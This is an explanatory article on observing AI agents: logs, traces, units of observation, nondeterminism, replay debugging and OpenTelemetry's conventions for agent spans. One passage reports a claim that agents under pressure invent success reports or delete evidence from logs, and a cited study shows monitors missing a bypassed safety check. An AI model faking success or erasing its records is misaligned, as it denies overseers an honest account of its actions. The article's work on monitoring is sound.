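# What to observe when monitoring AI agents, and why ordinary software logs fall short

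## Agents, logs and the unit of observation

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system that produces text in response to text, repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until it stops. Companies use agents to write software, deal with customers and carry out research. Since an agent can change files, send messages and move money, its operators keep a record of what it does and check it for faults. Their methods come from ordinary software, where a programmer sets the steps in advance. An agent chooses its own steps and may choose different ones when given the same task again, so it is unclear whether one entry in its record should cover a single action or the whole task.

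### How an agent works

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguished agents from workflows in a December 2024 engineering post. In a workflow, prewritten code sets the order in which models and tools run, whereas in an agent the model directs its own process and tool use.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles a prompt, the text the model receives, from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model then outputs either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to outside software, such as a database query, a payment or a command to list the files in a folder. The model cannot execute the tool call itself, so the program executes it, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to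 the model. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. One user request may lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a small example. A user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in one program file. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the program file and the test file, edits the program, and runs the tests again. All three now pass, and the agent writes one sentence to the user and stops. The model arrived at this order of steps by reacting to each result, without anyone specifying it.

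A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from instruction to stop. A trajectory is the ordered record of a run, including its model outputs, tool calls and results. A session is a continuous stretch of work with an agent and may contain several user requests. Anthropic's software gives every session an identifier, and a user can resume a session with its earlier context restored.

Suppliers disagree on what counts as a "turn" within a run, so a figure for "turns per run" means little without the definition used. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between the user's message and the agent's final reply. Anthropic's documentation defines a turn as one round trip of model output and tool results, so the test-fixing run has four turns by Anthropic's count and one by Bolin's. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the Copilot command-line agent, defines a turn as a single call to the model.

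A saved trajectory may also differ from the text the model received at a given step. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and when a conversation nears that limit, both Codex and Anthropic's software replace older material with a shorter summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, and lets operators run their own code beforehand to archive the full transcript. Saved reasoning may also be only partly readable. According to Bolin, the reasoning entries that Codex carries from one model call to the next contain a short readable summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers decrypt. Even an operator who keeps everything on the user's machine can therefore read only the summary.

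### What ordinary monitoring records

A log is a time-ordered record of events that software writes as it runs. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an event as an "observable occurrence" in a computing asset and divides a log into entries, each describing one event. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a project that supplies tools for producing such records, gives a sample entry. It is a single line with a time, some identifying numbers and a message that a request for a site's home page has started. Log lines usually lack context, such as where a call came from, and do not necessarily belong to any particular user's request.

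A metric is a number that summarises many events over a period, such as the share of requests that failed in the last five minutes. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter by its reliability engineers, recommends four metrics for any user-facing service: how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail, and how close the system is to its capacity. The chapter also warns against averages, because a web service with an average response time of a tenth of a second can easily take five seconds to answer one request in a hundred. It suggests counting how many requests fall into each band of duration instead.

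Spans and traces supply the context that single log lines lack. A span is the record of one timed operation, with a start, an end, a parent operation and descriptive fields. A trace is the tree of spans that belong to one request or run. A request for a web page, for example, may pass through a gateway, a backend service and a database. Each step produces a span, and a root span at the top of the tree covers the whole request. The descriptive fields for a web request include the requested address and the returned status code. OpenTelemetry has separate conventions for agent spans. "Trace" also has a second meaning among people who test agents. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, uses it as a synonym for "trajectory", whether or not the record consists of timed operations.

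Operators use these records to detect a failure, find its cause and prove afterwards what happened. Google describes the first two uses as finding out what is broken and why. A metric usually reveals the symptom, such as a site returning error codes, while a trace helps to locate the step behind it, which may be a database refusing connections. The proof is for auditors and investigators. Scarfone and Souppaya list auditing, forensic analysis and internal investigations among the purposes of a log, and an entry is useful for these even if nobody reads it for a year.

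Two problems that people associate with agents existed before agents. The first is a wrong answer returned with a success code. A web server reports the outcome of a request with a number, and 200 means success. Google's engineers count a 200 reply with the wrong content as an error, and say that only an end-to-end test can detect it. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a shop whose website is always up but does not always put the black shoes in the basket when a customer clicks on them. The second problem is behaviour that varies from one occasion to the next. Large systems spread over many machines commonly have intermittent faults that engineers struggle to reproduce on their own computers, and OpenTelemetry offers tracing partly as a remedy.

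### An invented example: two refunds

In this invented example, an online shop has an agent that handles refunds. A customer paid 480 dollars for a camera and returned it after 40 days. Under its current policy, the shop refunds half the price of goods returned after more than 30 days, so the correct refund is 240 dollars. Under an earlier policy, it refunded the full price. The agent keeps notes between runs in a store called its memory, and one of them still describes the earlier policy.

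Suppose that the agent runs twice from identical copies of the shop's records, with the same instruction to refund order 7731 according to policy. In the first run it looks up the order, reads the refund policy, works out the sum and pays 240 dollars. The shop's services write three lines:

```
10:14:02  GET   /orders/7731            200   41 ms
10:14:05  GET   /policies/refunds       200   38 ms
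10:14:11  POST  /orders/7731/refund     200  212 ms
```

In the second run it looks up the order, reads the note in its memory in place of the policy, works out the sum and pays 480 dollars:

```
10:31:40  GET   /orders/7731            200   43 ms
10:31:43  GET   /memory/refund-policy   200   12 ms
10:31:48  POST  /orders/7731/refund     200  205 ms
```

Every call in both runs correctly returns "success", because the order and the note existed and the payment system paid what the agent requested. The error rate is therefore zero. A trace would group each run's lines under a root span and show two trees of the same shape with similar timings. The overall run status doesn't distinguish the runs either, because Anthropic's software marks a run "success" when the agent finishes normally rather than hitting a spending limit or crashing, and both runs finished normally.

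To tell the runs apart, a monitor would first need the amount refunded, which was in the body of the last request. These services log only the address and the status. Even with the amounts logged, the second run would look normal, because 480 dollars is exactly what the customer paid for the camera. To recognise the overpayment, the monitor also needs the date of the return and the policy in force that day, and to explain it, the text of the memory note and some indication of the note's age.

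The middle line differs between the runs, and someone who knew what to look for might stop at it. But reading a saved note is not in itself a fault. If the note had been up to date, the same three lines would have appeared in the log of a correct refund.

Anthropic's guide to testing agents distinguishes what an agent reports from the outcome, which is the state of the world after the run. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide's illustrative checks for a refund task require a processed refund in the shop's records and a payment request of no more than 100. A language model also judges whether the agent's answer is based on the result of a policy lookup. In the camera example, both runs would pass the first check because both left a processed refund. Both would also pass the payment check if the shop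 had set the limit at 500 dollars. The policy check would fail the second run, but it would also fail an agent that had relied on a correct note.

Someone who does not know the policy can also notice the problem by comparing the two runs. They produced different sums for the same order and instruction, so at least one sum must be wrong, though the comparison alone does not show which.

### What counts as one item

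The unit of observation is whatever a monitor treats as one item. The term comes from statistics. *Units of observation and units of analysis*, a section of a statistics textbook, defines the unit of observation as what a researcher measures and the unit of analysis as what the researcher draws conclusions about. Its example is a study that compares 100 hairs from one blond man with 100 hairs from one dark-haired man. The researcher has measured 200 hairs but has a sample of two, because hairs on one head share shampoo, sunlight and genes.

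For agents, the corresponding distinction is between the unit recorded and the unit judged. The shop's services record six single requests, but these come from two runs, and whether the agent paid the right refund must be judged per run. The three calls within a run are not independent, since every call after the first depends on what the agent had already read. Two hundred successful calls from two runs would therefore be evidence about only two refunds.

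*Unit of analysis and unit of observation*, from a textbook on research methods, adds that the research question determines the unit of analysis, while the method of collecting data largely determines the unit of observation. A researcher studying young children, for example, may have to question their parents, because the children may not describe their own behaviour accurately. Operators of agents are often in a similar position, because their existing tools produce one entry per request but their questions concern whole tasks.

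A monitor can store single calls and still judge whole runs if every entry carries an identifier for its run. Codex also gives each tool call an identifier, which is repeated on the call's result. The six log lines above have no run identifier. They can be sorted into two runs only because the runs took place seventeen minutes apart. With fifty refunds in progress at once, nobody could tell which lines belonged to which run. Single calls, however, can't be reconstructed from a summary of the run. If the shop had kept only each run's final message and total cost, no later analysis could recover the call that read the old note.

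Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, call the unit of observation for agents "undefined". The candidates, from the smallest to the largest, are these:

| Unit | What one item contains | Items in the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | One prompt and the output that the model produced from it | Eight, four in each run: three that ended in a tool call and one that ended in the closing message |
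| Tool call | One request to outside software and its result | Six, three in each run |
| Trajectory | All the model outputs, tool calls and results of one run, in order | Two |
| Set of runs | Several trajectories of the same task | One, which holds both runs |
| Group of agents | The trajectories of agents that work together, and what passes between them | None, as a single agent does all the work |

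The last row would fill up quickly if the shop split the work among several agents. Many agents can start subagents, which are other agents that handle part of a task. In Anthropic's software, a subagent begins with a fresh conversation, and only its final response goes back to the main agent, as a tool result. If a subagent had read the outdated note and reported that a full refund was due, the main agent's trajectory would contain that conclusion but not the note.

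## IBM's comparison of agents with conventional software

In a July 2026 paper, Steinder and Franke of IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center compare agents with two older kinds of platform: operating systems, which run programs on one machine, and cloud platforms, which run services across many machines. For each of thirteen things the older platforms provide, they ask what it guarantees, whether the guarantee still holds for agents, and what would have to change. One of the thirteen is observability, the ability to tell from a system's records what it is doing.

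The IBM researchers consider three units of observation and find a problem with each. A single model call is too fine-grained, and a full trajectory is expensive. A distribution over trajectories shows how often the agent takes each course on the same task, but it requires many runs, which are not available in production.

To illustrate the point about distributions, suppose an agent overpays a refund in one run out of fifty. An operator would need about 150 runs of the same task to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the overpayment at least once, but a shop refunds each order only once. The shop could run the agent 150 times on copies of its records, though that would be a test rather than an observation of production.

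The objections to the smaller units are less clear-cut. Since each prompt repeats the conversation so far, the record of the last model call alone may contain nearly everything the agent had read. Steinder and Franke do not specify where the expense comes from. If each of 100 steps adds 2 kilobytes of text, the run comes to 200 kilobytes, or about 10 megabytes if the operator stores every prompt in full. Either amount is cheap to store, but having a person or another model read some 30,000 words for every run is expensive.

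"Undefined" also sounds more final than the paper's own ratings. Steinder and Franke rate observability as partly solved because prototypes exist, and they expect new engineering on known foundations to solve the rest. They rate failure detection as an open problem that needs new theory. Other researchers have picked the trajectory as their unit. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) treats it as the agent's equivalent of a program's execution trace and bases its account of debugging on it.

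The IBM paper is a position paper, and its case rests on reasoning. It describes a prototype platform that includes tracing, but it does not measure how often agents fail in the ways it lists, or how many failures a monitor would catch using different units of observation.

### Five assumptions behind ordinary logs

The paper's list of broken assumptions covers scheduling, memory and security as well as records. Five of them matter to someone reading a log.

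An ordinary log can be short because, if it gives the software version and the request, an engineer can usually work out from the code which steps the program took. This works only if the same input gives the same behaviour. The two refund runs had the same input but behaved differently, so an agent's log has to record the choice the agent made.

Logs also depend on failures producing a signal. A crashed program sends the operating system a signal, and a failed request returns an error code. Kubernetes, a widely used cloud platform, checks each program at intervals and restarts it if it does not respond. Steinder and Franke point out that such a check cannot distinguish a correct reply from an incorrect one when both return status 200. In their example, an agent takes the instruction "clean up old records" as permission for a bulk deletion. The database would delete the records and correctly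 return success.

Even in ordinary software, this assumption held only in part. In *Be Conservative*, Yuan, Park and colleagues examined 250 failures and found that 77 percent produced explicit patterns such as error return codes. In 57 percent of the 250, the software did not log an error of this kind even though it was detectable. A programmer can fix that omission by adding a line that logs the code, but the bulk deletion produces no error code to log.

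Engineers usually start investigating a fault by running the program again with the same input to reproduce it. This may not work with an agent. An agent that overpays in one run out of fifty will probably pay the right sum when the engineer tries it, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the fault has gone.

Conventional monitoring also depends on knowing in advance which paths a program can take. Programmers put log statements where they expect trouble, and operators set time limits because they know roughly how long a request should take. Steinder and Franke observe that nobody can compute an agent's longest running time beforehand, because the number of model calls depends on what the model outputs along the way. Nobody can predict the agent's tool calls from its code either, because the code is mostly a loop that runs the same few lines whether the agent reads a policy, reads a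 note or deletes a table. A log entry that gives the line of code therefore reveals very little about what the agent did.

The remaining assumption is that a program reports its own status truthfully, which operating systems and cloud platforms both rely on to detect failures. Steinder and Franke write that agents under pressure can invent reports of success or delete evidence from logs. They cite two studies for this, from 2024 and 2026, but do not estimate how common it is. An agent can also make a false report without trying to conceal anything. The agent that paid 480 dollars could report that the refund followed policy, because the outdated note was the only statement of policy in its prompt. For deliberate cases, Steinder and Franke recommend an audit record that the agent cannot change.

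### Temporal displacement

Steinder and Franke use "temporal displacement" for a gap between the step where something goes wrong and the step where the failure appears. In their example, a stale memory record at step 3 causes a failure at step 18. They add no detail, but an agent might, for instance, read a saved note at step 3 that a supplier delivers within two days, when delivery now takes ten. It would then draw up a schedule, book staff and prepare orders based on the note, and at step 18 the supplier's system would reject the delivery date.

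The log records the error at step 18 and shows step 3 as a successful read that took a few milliseconds. A monitor that judges each call separately would pass step 3 and flag step 18, where the agent did nothing wrong given what it had read. A monitor that examined only the last ten steps before an error would miss the note. Even with the whole trajectory, an investigator would have to check seventeen earlier steps and find out how old the note was. If the conversation had grown long, the software might also have replaced the note with a summary by step 18.

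Ordinary programs can also fail late, for example by storing a wrong value and crashing much later when they use it. An engineer can then trace the value back through the variables to its source. In an agent, the note enters the prompt along with everything else, and the model's output does not show which part of the prompt it depended on. Steinder and Franke want platforms to trace every output back through the reasoning, tool calls and memory reads behind it, and to record how fresh each memory was. They do not explain how a platform would link an output to one passage of a prompt, and a list of what the model had read by then is not enough to establish that link.

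### Why runs of the same task differ

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same text every time.

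In practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits for each of these values, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1230 plus 4 rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 plus 8 rounds to 1240.

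The order changes because servers process requests from many users together, in batches. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the routines on the server's chips split up their additions according to the size of the batch. The same request may go through a different order of additions when more people are using the service. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the tiny difference this makes can decide which one ranks higher.

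Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 had "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 had "New York City". After the lab changed the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of the new routines, up from 26 with the original ones.

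No step in this process is random from the server's side, since the same full set of requests would give the same outputs. But a user cannot see or control what other users send. The same input is therefore guaranteed to give the same output only if "input" means everything the server was processing at the time, rather than one user's request.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 paper, found that rounding differences in early tokens can lead a reasoning model into a different chain of thought and change its accuracy. In an agent, a different word may mean a different tool call, whose result then goes into the next prompt and can cause further differences.

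The environment also changes between runs, such as when an order ships, a web page shows a new price, or the agent's memory gains a note. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) also mentions retries, which change how many times a step runs. In the refund example, both runs started from identical copies of the shop's records, so the difference came from the model's choices and not the environment.

An operator has limited control over this. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw but not the rounding. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that some current models may not accept a temperature setting. Users of a hosted model also depend on the supplier to change the server's routines.

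### Rerun and replay

Rerunning a task lets the model choose again, whereas a replay steps through a past run using its recorded model outputs and tool results, so the model makes no new choices. Steinder and Franke write that replay debugging does not reproduce an agent's failures, because identical inputs lead to a different path on each run. Their reasoning applies to reruns, and not to all of them, since some repeat the earlier path. A replay from a complete record follows the same path every time.

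Chawla and Koul, both at Microsoft, built a tool that shows what a complete record involves. A developer marks every point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. Each time the agent passes one of these points, the tool stores the input, the output, and details such as the model version and sampling settings. It also numbers the passes, so that in a replay the third model call receives the third stored output. The agent's ordinary code runs again, but no request goes to the model.

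The tool replayed six recorded failures twenty times each without any divergence. The tests used three-step agents with simulated models, so they show that the mechanism works, but not how well it would handle a long run on a live model.

A replay can go wrong if something that affected the run is missing from the record, usually a clock reading or a database result. If the developer forgets to mark a call to the clock or database, the call runs live during the replay and may return something new. The replay tool can't yet handle tool calls that run in parallel. It raises an error if the agent's code passes a marked point more or fewer times than before, but it doesn't detect a change in order if the counts stay the same. A full record copies prompts and tool arguments, which may contain personal data or passwords. The replay tool removes these before storing anything.

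Replaying a recorded run helps establish what happened, but it cannot show whether a repair works, because every stored output comes back unchanged. Chawla and Koul therefore let the developer run new code live at some points and use the recorded outputs for the rest. In one incident, a user asks for a trade worth about $1,000 and the agent sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test passes the recorded faulty order to a repaired trading tool and checks that the tool blocks it.

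To see how much such tests catch, the researchers made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools. The tests detected 51. Another 110 did not change the decision on the recorded input. No test built from that recording could have detected them, because even an exact replay only shows how a tool handles that one input. The remaining 31 changed details that the tests deliberately ignored, such as a status label, and the tools still blocked the action.

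Shah combines replay and rerun to find out which step caused a failure. His tool keeps the recorded steps up to a chosen point, then reruns the model from there to the end. It repeats this many times and counts how often the run fails. Shah places the cause at the latest step where rerunning the model still makes a detectable difference to the outcome, because after that step the run is already set to fail.

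The method suits temporal displacement. If the model chose again at step 10 of the delivery example, the run would probably fail again because the note would still be in the prompt. But Shah's tool can also replace the result of an earlier tool call, so an investigator could swap the old note for a current one and see whether the failures stop. This requires tools that are safe to call repeatedly and the exact state at that step, including the instructions, tool descriptions and full message history, which few ordinary logs contain. Shah tested the method on small artificial cases where he had planted the cause, and excluded tools with real side effects.

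### What would remain with a deterministic model

Imagine that the model always gave the same output for the same prompt. The refund agent would then overpay on order 7731 every time it read the outdated note, and the payment system would return status 200 every time. The wrong refund would be just as hard to see in the log. Several of the five assumptions fail for reasons that have nothing to do with randomness:

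| Assumption | With a deterministic model | Why it fails for agents |
|---|---|---|
| The same input gives the same behaviour | Holds again | Random sampling and rounding |
| A rerun reproduces the fault | Holds again, if the operator also restores the data that the agent read | Randomness and a changing environment |
| Failure announces itself through a status code | Still fails | People state the task in ordinary language, and no code reports whether the result fits it |
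| The possible paths are known in advance | Still fails | The model chooses each step in response to what it has read |
| The program reports its status truthfully | Still fails | The report is text that the model composes |

Untruthful reports, unpredictable tool calls and goals that software cannot check come from giving a program an open-ended task in ordinary language and letting it decide how to proceed. All three would therefore persist in a deterministic agent, although Steinder and Franke attribute them to agents' random behavior.

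Randomness makes these problems worse. A deterministic agent that handled a prompt correctly in a test would always handle that prompt correctly, while a single success from a random agent proves less. But production rarely repeats a prompt exactly, since customers word their requests differently and dates and order numbers change, and a deterministic model can still respond differently to two wordings of the same request. A company that switched to deterministic inference could reproduce a run by repeating it, but would still miss the overpayment.

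### The objection from concurrent software

Nondeterminism alone cannot explain why ordinary logs fall short for agents, because much conventional software is also nondeterministic, and engineers still log it and find its faults. In a program with several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time, the order in which threads access the same data can differ from run to run. In a distributed service, the order in which messages between machines arrive can also vary.

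One of their methods is causal ordering. *Logical clocks* explains that comparing timestamps cannot establish which of two events on different machines came first, because the machines' clocks may disagree. Leslie Lamport's 1978 paper *Time, clocks, and the ordering of events in a distributed system* defines an order that does not need clocks. An event happened before another if the first came earlier in the same process, if the first was the sending of a message and the second was its receipt, or if a chain of such links leads from the first to the second. If two events are not linked in any of these ways, they have no order, and neither can have caused the other. An engineer can use this order to list every event that might have led to a failure, even if the system never behaves the same way again.

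For agents, a causal link from the run that wrote a memory note to the run that read it would show where the stale record came from. Within a single run, causal ordering does very little to narrow down the cause of a failure, because each model call receives the results of the earlier steps. In the delivery example, steps 1 to 17 all happened before step 18, so any of them might have caused the failure.

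Engineers also use record-and-replay debugging, which long predates agents. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a debugger that began at Mozilla. It records everything that enters a program from outside, mainly the operating system's replies and the timing of interruptions. It then reruns the program, supplying the recorded values at the same points. To keep threads from racing each other, rr runs only one at a time and records each switch between them. On important workloads, programs took less than twice as long to run while being recorded.

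Chawla and Koul and Shah apply the same idea to agents by treating the model's output as another external input. This works, but it recovers less than rr does. When rr replays a program, it repeats the program's computation, so an engineer can stop anywhere and inspect any value. When an agent's run is replayed from stored outputs, the engineer can see that the model chose to read the memory note but can't inspect the computation behind that choice. O'Callahan and colleagues also assume that the recorded program will not try to subvert the recording, which an operator cannot safely assume of an agent with permission to edit its own logs.

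Many faults in distributed software can be diagnosed without a special recorder. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues studied 198 failures that users had reported in five distributed systems. According to a 2016 blog summary with the same title, 74 percent of these failures were certain to occur given the right sequence of inputs, and in 84 percent the logs contained every event that triggered the failure. In the refund example, the trigger is the text of a note, which the shop's log omits. The shop could fix this by logging what the agent reads, even though the agent would be no more predictable.

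Steinder and Franke anticipate part of this objection. They acknowledge that thread scheduling and networks make the behavior of conventional systems vary, but reply that engineers of those systems treat the variation as a problem to eliminate or control rather than as a source of value.

This reply is a weak argument about recording, because a recorder works equally well whether or not anyone wants the variation. rr prevents some variation by running one thread at a time, but it records the rest. Some people who work on language models also take the traditional engineer's view. Thinking Machines Lab treats rounding differences as a defect to fix, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that model-serving software has begun to adopt routines like the lab's. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that variation between outputs is valuable and that removing it does harm. That argument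 is probably weaker for rounding differences, which nobody chose for their benefits, than for random sampling, which operators often choose.

The reply is stronger when it comes to judging runs. An engineer has good reason to suspect a fault if a conventional program gives two different results for the same input, but a coding agent may repair the same program in two different ways that are both right. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, therefore have the operator list, before a run, the properties that later steps depend on. For a coding agent, these might include the tested behaviour, new dependencies and the files it changed. Two results count as equivalent if they agree on every listed property, and a fixed check determines whether a result may take effect.

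For refunds, the list would include the sum paid but not the wording of the agent's closing message. The runs that paid 240 and 480 dollars would then correctly count as different. But runs can agree and still be wrong. If both runs had read the outdated note, both would have paid 480 dollars, and only a check against the current policy would have caught the error.

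## OpenTelemetry's records of agent steps

Distributed tracing follows a web request from one service to the next, and OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI apply this method to agents. Each model call or tool call becomes a span, the record of one timed operation. The conventions also set common names for operations and descriptive fields so that one monitoring tool can read the records of agents built with different software.

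### Operations and fields

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines an `invoke_agent` span for one invocation of an agent and a less common `create_agent` span for setting up an agent on a remote service. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers the steps inside a run. A model call is usually a `chat` span, a tool call is an `execute_tool` span, and a search of a document store is a `retrieval` span.

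| Span | Main fields | Fields the operator must switch on |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; requested model; token counts | Standing instructions, messages in and out, tool descriptions |
| `chat` | Provider; requested model and responding model; temperature; token counts; reason the output ended | The same |
| `execute_tool` | Tool's name and type; identifier of the call | Arguments and result |
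| `retrieval` | Identifier of the data source; requested model | Search text and list of documents found |

All four also have a field for the type of error, which the software fills in only if the operation ended in one.

The `chat` span records the model that the program requested and the model that answered in separate fields. In the documentation's examples these are `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613`, so an operator investigating a run that went wrong can see which version the general name referred to at the time. There is also a field for the random seed, a number that some suppliers accept to make outputs more repeatable. According to the field's definition, requests with the same seed are only "more likely" to return the same result.

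The right-hand column matters most for judging a run, but it is empty by default. OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts and outputs because they often contain sensitive information and are large enough to raise storage costs. An operator who wants the text can put it directly on the spans, which the project considers best suited to testing, or store it elsewhere with separate access controls and put a reference on the span. The project recommends the second option for production where volume or privacy is a concern, but it has not yet documented a common way to write the reference.

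An earlier version of the conventions recorded each message in a conversation as a separate event. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, long conversations produced many small events that were hard to query and correlate. If the operator records messages, the current version puts the whole list on the span of the model call.

### Are the conventions stable?

OpenTelemetry gives both of the documents above, and every span they define, the status "Development". The only fields marked stable in their tables are general ones that ordinary web services also use, such as the error type and the server's address. Some articles from mid-2026 nevertheless call the conventions stable. Business Tech Navigator, for example, presents them as a release that establishes a "unified, vendor-neutral framework".

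Those two documents are no longer the current version. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository and says the project no longer maintains the old page. OpenTelemetry (2026) created the new repository on 5 May, and the move followed in June. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, checked the repository on 21 August and found the conventions still marked "Development", with no official release. This is better evidence than a news item about a launch because Wang works from the repository itself. The June move may have caused the confusion, because the main project marked its old definitions as deprecated at the same time, and readers could assume a finished version had replaced them.

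Because of this status, field names can still change between versions. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, and Greptime lists further changes in each of the next four versions. To avoid breaking existing dashboards, the project says that software already using the older names should keep them unless the operator asks for the new ones. Two agents in one company can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry but record the same fact under different names. A search for the new name would miss every run that used the old one, without any error message.

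### The faulty refund as a tree of spans

In the refund example, the agent that read the outdated note and paid 480 dollars made three tool calls and four model calls. With a span for the run as a whole, that makes eight spans. The token counts here are invented, like the rest of the example:

```
invoke_agent refund-agent         10:31:38   11.5 s
├─ chat model-a                   10:31:38    1.9 s   in   900   out  40
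├─ execute_tool get_order         10:31:40    43 ms
├─ chat model-a                   10:31:40    2.9 s   in 1,100   out  45
├─ execute_tool read_memory       10:31:43    12 ms
├─ chat model-a                   10:31:43    5.0 s   in 1,180   out 160
├─ execute_tool issue_refund      10:31:48   205 ms
└─ chat model-a                   10:31:48    1.4 s   in 1,360   out  50
```

Unlike the shop's log, the tree links the calls of one run, because every span carries its trace's identifier. It also includes the model calls, which the shop's services could not record and which took 11.2 of the 11.5 seconds. An engineer can sort runs by agent version and model to check whether a new version of either changed the agent's behaviour.

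The token counts give a faint clue to the fault. The prompt grew by 80 tokens between the second and third model calls. The model's own output accounted for 45 of those, so the text from memory was about 35 tokens long. A full refund policy would probably be several hundred tokens. An engineer who noticed the difference could tell that the agent had based the payment on a sentence or two.

But nothing in the tree marks the refund as wrong. No span has an error type, and the default settings leave out the amount because it was an argument of the `issue_refund` call. If the shop turns on recording of arguments and results, the trace will include the $480 amount and the text of the note.

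Even then, the record doesn't show the note's age unless the memory tool returns a date with the text, because the conventions have no field for it on a tool call. For a `retrieval` span, the record of each document should contain at least an identifier and a relevance score, but a two-year-old document can still have a high score. The shop could add its own field for the date someone last confirmed each note. A monitor could then flag any payment made after the agent read a note that no one had confirmed recently.

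The record also lacks the current policy, because the agent never read it, so a monitor has to get it from somewhere else. As Wang explains, another program or a person has to judge the response, but OpenTelemetry can attach the resulting score, label and explanation to it with a `gen_ai.evaluation.result` event.

The spans also don't show why the agent made its choice. It could have consulted the policy but used its memory instead. With message recording on, the model's output may include a remark such as "I already have the refund rules in my notes", or it may contain only the tool call. Some suppliers encrypt the model's reasoning, as OpenAI does for Codex, and no setting in the operator's tracing software can recover it.

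TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* also points out that the agent's name, identifier and version show a developer which software ran, but don't show an auditor who authorised it to act or within what limits. In the example, the trace names `refund-agent` but does not record whether anyone had approved it to pay out 480 dollars without asking.

*AgentTrace*, a February 2026 paper, proposes a framework that keeps three kinds of record: operational (such as function calls and their timing), "cognitive" (such as prompts, outputs and any reasoning text the model produces), and contextual (exchanges with databases and other outside services). In the refund case, the cognitive records could include the model's reason for trusting the note, if it gave one. That would help an investigator, although the stated reason may not match what determined the model's choice. The abstract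 claims minimal overhead but reports no test of whether the cognitive and contextual records help anyone find a fault.

### Finding faults from traces

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, did run such a test for traces. They took five applications in which three to five agents work together, including one that writes database queries and one that drafts a book. They inserted code that could cause faults at the points where an agent calls a tool, a model, a safety check or another agent. Some of the ten kinds of fault they used were obvious, such as a tool returning an error, while others left everything looking normal, such as a tool result with altered content.

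Each application processed five inputs under each of the ten faults and again without a fault, which produced 275 traces, 250 of them faulty. The tracing tool Langfuse recorded the spans with their timing, status, inputs and outputs. The researchers removed markers and labels that would have revealed the fault, but left in its effects, such as error statuses and delays. They then gave the traces to five language models, one trace at a time. Each model had to rank the likely faults, with "no fault" as an eleventh option, and identify the spans that supported its answer.

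The best of the five models, DeepSeek-v4-pro, gave the right fault as its first answer in 24.8 percent of the faulty traces. Guessing would have scored about 9 percent, and the four smaller models scored between 13.6 and 19.2 percent. In the cases that had a definite location, DeepSeek-v4-pro identified the right component 31 percent of the time, and both the fault and the location 22 percent of the time. It correctly identified 22 of the 25 fault-free runs, so it raised few false alarms.

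The averages hide large differences between faults. For each kind, the last column gives the number of cases out of 25 in which DeepSeek-v4-pro had the right fault among its first three choices:

| Inserted fault | Evidence in the trace | Found, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | Error status on the tool's span | 24 |
| Request to another agent times out | Timeout error on the span | 23 |
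| Tool is slow | A delay of 15 seconds | 11 |
| Task goes to the wrong agent | A different recipient than in the fault-free run | 10 |
| Another agent is slow | A delay mixed with that agent's normal working time | 7 |
| Tool result has altered content | Different content than in the fault-free run | 4 |
| Call goes to the wrong tool | A different tool, whose data does not fit | 3 |
| Agent repeats a call | At least three identical calls | 2 |
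| Safety check lets a forbidden request through | A "pass" for a request that breaks the rules | 1 |
| Oversized response fills the model's context | Output over 1.3 times the normal size | 0 |

The model found 85 faults, of which 47 were of the two kinds that leave an explicit error on a span. An ordinary alert on error codes would have caught those without a language model. The traces helped it much less with the faults that are specific to agents. The models usually mistook a bypassed safety check for a normal run, because a false "pass" looks the same as a true one unless the reader knows that the request broke the rules.

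The altered tool result most resembles the refund example, where the agent also received well-formed but wrong text. DeepSeek-v4-pro's first three choices included the right answer in 4 of 25 such cases. The main test used a compact version of each trace, with one line per span and a short preview of its output, but the missing text does not explain the poor result. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-v4-pro the full traces, its first choice was right in 21.6 percent of cases, slightly fewer than with the compact version.

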